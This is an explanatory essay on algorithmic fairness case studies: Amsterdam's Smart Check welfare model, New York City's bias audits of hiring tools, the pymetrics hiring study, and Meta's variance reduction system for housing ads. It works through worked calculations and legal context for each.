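A rough calculation supports this. Suppose half the training cases were positive, 7% of live applications are, and the two sets of files are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27 that the file deserves investigation. The starting odds were 1 in training but are only 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075 in live use, so the odds at the same score fall to 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To investigate only people whose files had at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

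Raising the threshold would have been easy but might not have removed the new bias, which may have come from how the training cases were selected. They all came from past investigations, so the data probably included few ordinary applications that had never aroused suspicion. The new weights balanced nationalities within that unusual group. If nationality was less closely related to problem files among ordinary applicants, the same weights would have overcorrected. This would fit the reversal, but the published figures cannot confirm it.

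Subjective labels are another possible cause. Sennay Ghebreab of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, which the city says it consulted, notes that a model trained on past investigations can learn the investigators' biases. Those biases can also distort the test. Suppose a model flags 100 honest Dutch applicants and 100 honest non-Dutch applicants, and investigators wrongly find fault with 10 of the Dutch applicants and 30 of the non-Dutch applicants. The records will show 90 false positives among Dutch applicants and 70 among non-Dutch applicants, so the investigators' prejudice against non-Dutch applicants would look like the model's bias against Dutch applicants. The same problem could affect the city's finding that its caseworkers were biased against Dutch nationals.

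Some of the reversal may also have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher figure for women would mean wrongly flagging only about 18 more people. The threshold seems a good explanation for the extra investigations, but we can't tell from the available evidence how much of the new bias came from the weights, the labels or chance.

### Stopping the pilot

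Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later explained that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed so much bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

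De Koning and some colleagues had wanted about another year to test and refine the model, which was reasonable in that the threshold, at least, was easy to change. But the city was experimenting on people who needed money to live on, and an investigation could delay their payments. Even with equal false positive shares, a model that increased investigations without finding more problems would have failed at its main purpose, and the city could reasonably have stopped the pilot for that reason alone.

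When the city stopped, however, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the corrected model disadvantaged. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

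Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the Council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the cost of living, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

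The city was probably right to stop the pilot, but the bias it had found in its caseworkers still needed attention. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. In a motion, the council also asked how the city prevents bias when it handles welfare applications, and the city described in a letter the steps it had taken so far.

There is no sign that Smart Check will return. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, and the register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. Debate about risk profiling has continued. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2025) records the government's reply to an MP who asked about reports that public bodies may profile people by risk without a specific law.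 In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and urged public bodies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026).

Unequal treatment can also arise after an investigation, where Smart Check's definition did not apply. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The agency's board had known of the analysis since December, but the minister called for a thorough investigation only after journalists reported it in October 2026.

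## New York City's hiring law: a measure fixed in advance for every employer

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law prescribes one calculation for every employer and every job it covers, so employers that screen applicants with software cannot choose the definition of fairness they think suits their purpose, as Amsterdam's officials did after comparing several. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

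A fixed measure prevents employers from choosing whichever formula makes them look best, and it lets job seekers, in principle, compare employers' figures.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets the "substantially" test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer who gives a score the same weight as several other criteria.

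The law covers software that only screens applicants at an early stage, even if a person makes the final choice. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, it does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

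An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary of the results. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Working out the impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so equal selection rates would give everyone a ratio of 1. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. *Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, includes an example with 14 combined categories. Six of them are enough to show how it works:

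| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

For Black men, the selection rate is 95 ÷ 226 = 42.0%, and the impact ratio is 42.0 ÷ 52.2 = 0.806.

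The combined categories are useful because looking at race and sex separately can hide a gap. In the same example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98 and Asian applicants as a whole have 0.95. An auditor could not tell from either figure that Asian women do noticeably worse than Asian men.

The ratio is less informative for small categories. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 Native American women, their ratio would have risen from 0.789 to 0.90. The city lets auditors omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants.

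The official example contains a mistake, because its tables disagree about Hispanic applicants. In the table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408, which gives an impact ratio of 0.97. In the combined table, it selects 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can be a poor guide to what an employer does with the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women's ratio for interviews is 5% ÷ 15% = 0.33.

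### A ratio without a pass mark

American employers knew the impact ratio long before the city adopted it. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, and three other federal bodies issued guidelines on hiring tests. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, officials would generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact".

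The rule belongs to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employment practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. When the ratio is low, the legality of the practice still depends on whether the job requires what the test measures and whether a fairer test would work as well.

The 0.8 rule of thumb can give odd results. A firm that accepts 95% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.84, which is above the threshold, although it rejects Black applicants at four times the rate of white applicants. A firm that accepts 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75, which is below it, although its rejection rates differ by half a percentage point.

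Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no threshold, and it does not require an employer to justify a low result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure might help someone sue. Wright and colleagues point out that this gives employers a reason not to publish. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

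### What the audit leaves out

A tool that selected applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 if enough people applied, but it would be useless for hiring. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. The city does not require auditors to check this.

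The city allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, but sets no standards for it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found that some of the test data consisted of applicant scores from a random number generator, so nobody can learn anything about the tool from the ratios calculated with them.

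The ratio also ignores errors. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each could do the job, and the tool selects 40 of each. All 40 selected men are qualified, but only 20 of the selected women are. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet the false negative rate is 20% for men and 60% for women. Employers would find these error rates hard to measure, since they rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The impact ratio requires only the number of people who applied and were selected in each group, which is probably its main practical advantage.

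The city's audit also omits age and disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the rule-making process that found industry lobbying had influenced the law's narrow focus on race and sex. The first hiring-algorithm case that the EEOC settled, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, which the city's audit would not show.

Many applicants do not report their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. The city's own example excludes 250 such people, and among the rest the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could change the ratio by assuming that all of them belonged to one group. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640 = 26.6%, and the ratio would fall to 0.51.

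This assumption is deliberately extreme. Under it, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%.

### Few audits and little enforcement

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, counts 14 audits among the 267 of these employers that had open jobs under the city's jurisdiction.

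The students, like other outsiders, could count the employers that complied but couldn't tell how many were breaking the law. An employer without an audit might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool wasn't covered. If two employers used the same software but gave it different weight, only one might need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

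Employers with bad results have more reason not to publish, so published results are a poor guide to the tools in use. In the 13 distinct audit reports that the students found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit has up to 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 combined), so even if only 4% of ratios were low, an audit would contain about one on average.

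Fixing the formula did not make the results comparable either. Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used as the comparison.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and received few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and operators misrouted 75% of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

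DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt, in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still described tighter enforcement as possible if the department carried out the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

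The law has also had an effect that lawmakers may not have wanted. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even without enforcement. If these employers went back to having people read CVs, their selection rates may have become more or less fair, but the law does not require anyone to measure them.

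### What pooling can hide

The city's example pools data on applicants to several employers. The department allows this even when the employers are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time.

Suppose the same vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
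|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50, for Black applicants |
| Driver | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50, for white applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a large gap, but the gaps are in opposite directions, so the pooled audit shows none. Pooling can also create a gap that no employer is responsible for. If one job has a selection rate of 80% for every group, another has a rate of 20% for every group, and Black applicants are more likely than others to apply to the second, their pooled selection rate will be lower even though neither job has a gap.

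*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling can matter in practice. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The target variable is therefore resemblance to existing staff, which may or may not predict job performance. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5. Employers usually reject the rest without human review.

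Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they calculated

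z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A gap counts if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. If a position selects 300 of 500 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.8, so the position has adverse impact. With a fifth as many applicants and the same selection rates, z is only 1.2, and the gap could easily be luck.

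Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
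| Adverse impact before the correction | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Adverse impact after the correction | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last three rows use the corrected results. About a tenth of the positions received more than a quarter of the applications from Black applicants, partly because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

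Only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions, as in the invented example, explain little of the difference between the pooled and separate results. The difference arose mostly because pooling combined the positions that had the largest gaps with many that had smaller ones.

Only 40% of the applicants in the study had reported their race, and many lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. The researchers also had no measure of how well the models predicted job performance, so they could not tell whether the gaps were illegal or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. But their case for testing each position separately is strong, because the federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job.

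The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, external researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. As in Amsterdam, a constraint applied during development did not guarantee the same balance among later applicants.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 6.4% of the people who apply to all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) will be rejected by all three. If the employers all use the same model on the same data, 40% will be. Each employer's audit would look the same in both cases, and every impact ratio could be 1.00.

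Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern among people who applied to several pymetrics positions. They found that 10% of those who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each position had independently rejected that share, about 3% of people with four applications and 0.02% of people with ten would have got no recommendation. The researchers also made a more careful comparison, using the actual rejection rate of each position a person applied to, and still found more people rejected by every position than independent decisions would produce.

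One reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Some employers also shared a model, so an applicant to two of them would get the same score twice. This was rare, so most of the excess probably came from different models that scored the same results similarly.

It is harder to say how much of the excess came from using a single vendor. Some people are weaker candidates for many jobs, and employers that share no vendor might reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. But the researchers had tried to make the fictitious applicants equally appealing, while real applicants differ. The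 comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of employers agreeing about who is qualified.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then considered only models that had applicants in common with the ones that had already assessed each person. A person would need to apply for 25 jobs that used those models to have less than a 0.1% chance of no application reaching a human recruiter, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

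An audit of selection rates cannot detect this, even if it covers every position, because it compares groups and does not track individuals across employers. Usually only the vendor has the records needed to track them.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The four-fifths rule has lost most of its official federal support since 2025. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The Justice Department announced that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, since employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent.

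This worry has some basis, since an employer who cares only about keeping a ratio above 0.8 can do so by applying a lower standard to one race. But the guidelines also let an employer justify a lower ratio by showing that the test measured something the job required. Burrows defends disparate-impact law as a protection for qualified workers of every background against barriers unrelated to the work.

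The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its rules, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The same week, the commission voted to stop collecting large companies' annual figures on their workers' race and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). New York City's audits take their categories from the federal form used to collect those figures.

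The agency cannot repeal Title VII, and Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute in 1991, so workers can still sue. In the best-known case about hiring software, Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley alleged that employers using Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that disparate-impact claims could proceed against Workday as an agent of those employers, and in May 2025 allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. The case concerns age, repeated rejection and a vendor's responsibility, none of which New York City's audits address.

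Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. It also requires employers to tell workers about the AI, but Cunningham and Witt report that the state postponed its detailed rules on how to do so.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose what a tool does and what data it analyses, but does not require an audit. Employers there cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software. A court may consider whether an employer tested the software for bias, which gives employers a reason to run tests the state has not prescribed.

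## Meta's housing advertisements: meeting the target while reaching fewer people

New York City's audits count only job applicants, so they miss anyone who never heard about the job. Many people find jobs and homes through advertisements on social media, where a platform's software determines who sees each one. In 2022 the US Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit by agreeing on a formal definition of fairness for housing advertisements. Meta met its first targets, but outside researchers who tested the system found that advertisements reached fewer people for the same money.

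### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

An advertiser first chooses an eligible audience, such as everyone within 20 miles of a block of flats. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Meta stopped housing advertisers from targeting people by sex, age or postcode. But only some eligible people will see the advertisement. Whenever one of them is about to reach an advertising slot, Meta runs an automatic auction. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

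total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a particular person is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. For example, a landlord might bid $10 per click and have a quality score that adds $0.05. If the model gives one man a 2% chance of clicking and one woman a 1% chance, the advertisement is worth $0.25 when shown to the man and $0.15 when shown to the woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth $0.20 for either of them, the man sees the landlord's advertisement and the woman sees the rival's. The audience could be skewed even if the predictions were equal, for example if other advertisers bid more for women.

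Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, a commentary on a separate lawsuit, cites a construction company whose job advertisements went to men 87% of the time, although the company had not targeted them by gender. In another test, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. ProPublica reported that the audience depended partly on how Facebook's software interpreted an advertisement's image and text.

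Meta argued that some of these differences may look reasonable because people differ in what they click on. But it accepted that people's interests can reflect past injustice, particularly in housing, and that better models might therefore not remove the differences. This is a good reason to measure who actually sees an advertisement, as the settlement requires.

### The settlement's measure

The government alleged that Meta's system violated the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing contacts. It also had to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, which brings the audience that sees a housing advertisement closer to the eligible audience.

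The measure counts impressions, meaning single showings of an advertisement. A group's eligible share is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of this advertisement's impressions. The gap, which the settlement calls "variance", is

gap = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

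If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, and 40% of the advertisement's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the gap is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.10. Moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would close it. A separate calculation for race uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues describe the system and defend the eligible audience as a baseline because Meta already restricts targeting and the ranking software cannot influence who is in that audience. They note that a gap of zero corresponds roughly to equal selection rates if targeting is only a loose guess at who might be interested, and to equal false negative rates if targeting identifies the people who qualify for the advertisement.

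The baseline can still be skewed. If a landlord targets the area around a mostly white suburb, the eligible audience is mostly white, and an advertisement with a gap of zero is still shown mostly to white people. The baseline also gives more weight to people who use Facebook heavily. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible but women see 60% of all advertisements, the target for women is 60%.

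The settlement sets targets for the share of housing advertisements that must have a small gap. These are the figures for advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, together with the first results that the outside reviewer checked, in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023):

| | First target | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap of at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
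| Sex, gap of at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, gap of at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, gap of at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

A gap of 10% allows larger disparities than it might seem to. In the 40/60 example, men see the advertisement at two-thirds the rate of women, which would fail the four-fifths rule from employment law. If a racial group makes up 10% of the eligible audience, it could receive no impressions and the gap would still be 10%. The 5% threshold is stricter, but 39% of advertisements are allowed to exceed it for race.

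The complaint concerned seven characteristics, including disability, religion and national origin, but the targets cover only sex and race. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) also criticises the system for ignoring combinations of traits. An advertisement shown only to white men and Black women, in equal numbers, could have a gap of zero for both sex and race.

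### Estimating race from surname and postcode

Facebook's users do not report their race, so Meta estimates it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and places. For example, a user might have a surname shared by a group that is 60% white and 40% Black, and live in a postcode that is home to 1 in every 10,000 white Americans and 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname and postcode figures for each race gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that the user is Black is 1.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6) = 73%. This assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

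Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability is above 50%. It would therefore count this user as Black, and would be wrong for 27% of such users. Guidehouse considered the threshold reasonable because it is common practice. With a higher threshold, Meta would make fewer mistakes but leave more people without an estimate.

Mistakes in inferring race can hide a gap. Suppose there are only two groups, and the method correctly classifies 80% of each. The mistakes partly cancel out, and the measured gap is 60% of the true one. A true gap of 15% would appear as 9%, inside the 10% threshold. The method may also count Black people in mostly white areas as white, which is a problem for a measure meant to open up housing. New York City avoids such errors by forbidding auditors to infer race, but its audits then leave out everyone who did not report their race.

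Meta also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. The noise tends to make Meta's results look worse than they are. When Guidehouse tested the calculation on invented data, noise raised the average gap from 5.0% to 6.7%, and the share of advertisements within the 5% threshold fell from 54.2% to 32.9%. For one advertisement, 30 runs on the same data gave gaps from 2.9% to 26.3%.

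### How the system changes bids

The system starts adjusting bids for a new advertisement only after a set number of impressions. It counts the audience so far by sex and estimated race, calculates the gap, and adjusts the advertiser's bid in later auctions. It repeats the measurement after each further batch of impressions. In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid by 1.6 raises the advertisement's value for the woman to $16 × 0.01 + $0.05 = $0.21, which beats the rival's $0.20. The system can also lower bids for people who resemble a group that has already received more than its share.

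The part of the software that adjusts bids is not given a user's gender or race. It receives a summary of the user's clicks and other interactions, and has learned by trial and error in a simulation which adjustments tend to narrow the gap. Meta acknowledges that these summaries are probably somewhat correlated with gender and race. Such proxies undermine fairness through unawareness, but this system seems to need them because it could not otherwise direct impressions towards one group.

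### Testing the same advertisement with and without the system

Guidehouse recalculated the gaps from totals that Meta supplied and got the same results as Meta. It received no information about advertisers' costs and ran no advertisements of its own, so it could not have found out whether the system made advertising more expensive.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated this as ordinary customers in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran six advertisements, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran two copies of each and labelled one as a housing advertisement to activate the system. They could not use real housing advertisements, because Meta might reject the unlabelled copy. They tested each advertisement for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

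The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter file, which records race. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their advertisements, but it did report the market area where those people lived. So the researchers chose only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others, which let them infer each viewer's race from their market area.

Without the system, the race gap was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, the gap fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The sex gap was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so it needed less correction.

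But on average, the copies with the system reached 9.82% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher. These figures largely measure the same effect, because each copy had the same budget. Meta had written that the kind of bid adjustment it planned to use does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays. The cost probably rose because the higher bids won auctions that the advertisement would otherwise have lost, where rival bids made impressions expensive.

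Each copy ran for one day on a $20 budget, so the percentages may not hold for large campaigns or for real housing advertisements. The two copies also went to separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition.

Another concern is that the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated this baseline by averaging the audiences of the copies that used the system. This partly guarantees that those copies will look close to the baseline. However, a separate check supports the estimate. The researchers had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, so the matched audience was about 43% Black, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. The finding about the race gap therefore seems sound, and the findings about reach and cost do not depend on the baseline.

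In October 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements in the United States, as Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced for the company. Imana and colleagues tested this by putting different labels on the hair-product advertisement:

| Label | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
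| Housing | 43–44% |

With the credit and employment labels, the race gap stayed above 10%. The evidence is limited to one advertisement shown to three audiences, but the difference between the labels is large. Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for credit and employment advertisements, and the researchers called on it to publish the targets it does use.

### What the measure allows

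If an advertisement for a flat is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive the same number of impressions. With an evenly split eligible audience, the advertisement's gap is therefore zero, even though only one woman has seen it. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement, as does Ebadolahi.

The targets also give a campaign with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. The settlement allows Meta to miss the 10% threshold for race on 19% of advertisements, and these could be the largest ones. Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political advertisements from 2024, for which Meta publishes data, as a stand-in for housing advertisements. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for only about 19%. The researchers did not show that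 Meta had favoured small campaigns, but separate targets for small and large campaigns would remove the possibility.

Finally, the measure permits levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Imagine an evenly split eligible audience in which everyone who sees an advertisement sees it once:

| | Men reached | Women reached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
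| Before | 200 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Levelled down | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Levelled up | 200 | 200 | 0% |

The settlement treats the last two rows as equally good. In four of the six pairs in the tests of the hair-product advertisement, the system reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared, which is close to levelling down, or worse. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the system not reduce an advertisement's total impressions.

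### Is levelling down always wrong?

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that this problem affects much of algorithmic fairness. Most formal definitions require only equality between groups, which a method may achieve by performing worse for somebody. They want developers to help the worse-off group instead, for example by setting a minimum level of performance for every group.

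Their argument is especially persuasive in medicine. If a screening tool finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, a hospital could equalise the false negative rates by missing more cancers in the first group. Some patients in the first group who might have lived would die, and nobody in the second group would be better off.

Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, reply that equality is valuable in itself, so an equal outcome can be better in one respect even if it benefits nobody. They need not favour levelling down, because the harm to the better-off group may matter more than the gain in equality. But they might accept a modest loss of reach in exchange for a more equal audience. Even someone who values equality for its own sake should prefer the outcome in the last row of the table, which is just as equal and informs 200 more people.

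Levelling down can also benefit the worse-off group when people compete for something scarce. If the advertisement is for a single flat and everyone who sees it has the same chance of getting it, levelling down raises the probability that a woman gets it from one-third to one-half. Ebadolahi's claim that no group benefits from levelling down is therefore too strong for some housing advertisements. The claim is more plausible for insurance, where one customer does not usually take another's place.

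### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler way to balance an audience. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared this with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of pairs, splitting the budget reached more people in each racial group and each sex, at a lower cost per person.

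This is good evidence that Meta's system was not the cheapest way to balance an audience, at least for small campaigns. It does not show that balancing an audience adds no cost, because the researchers compared the split campaigns with Meta's system, not with ordinary delivery. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups are more expensive to reach. Each additional trait would multiply the number of campaigns.

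The landlord in the earlier example could not copy the method, because Meta does not let housing advertisers target by sex and landlords rarely know the race of their audience. Meta could apply the method for them using its estimates of race. That would be easier to explain than the present system, but Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race before showing them an advertisement. Many users might reasonably object to such sorting, which Meta designed its current system to avoid.

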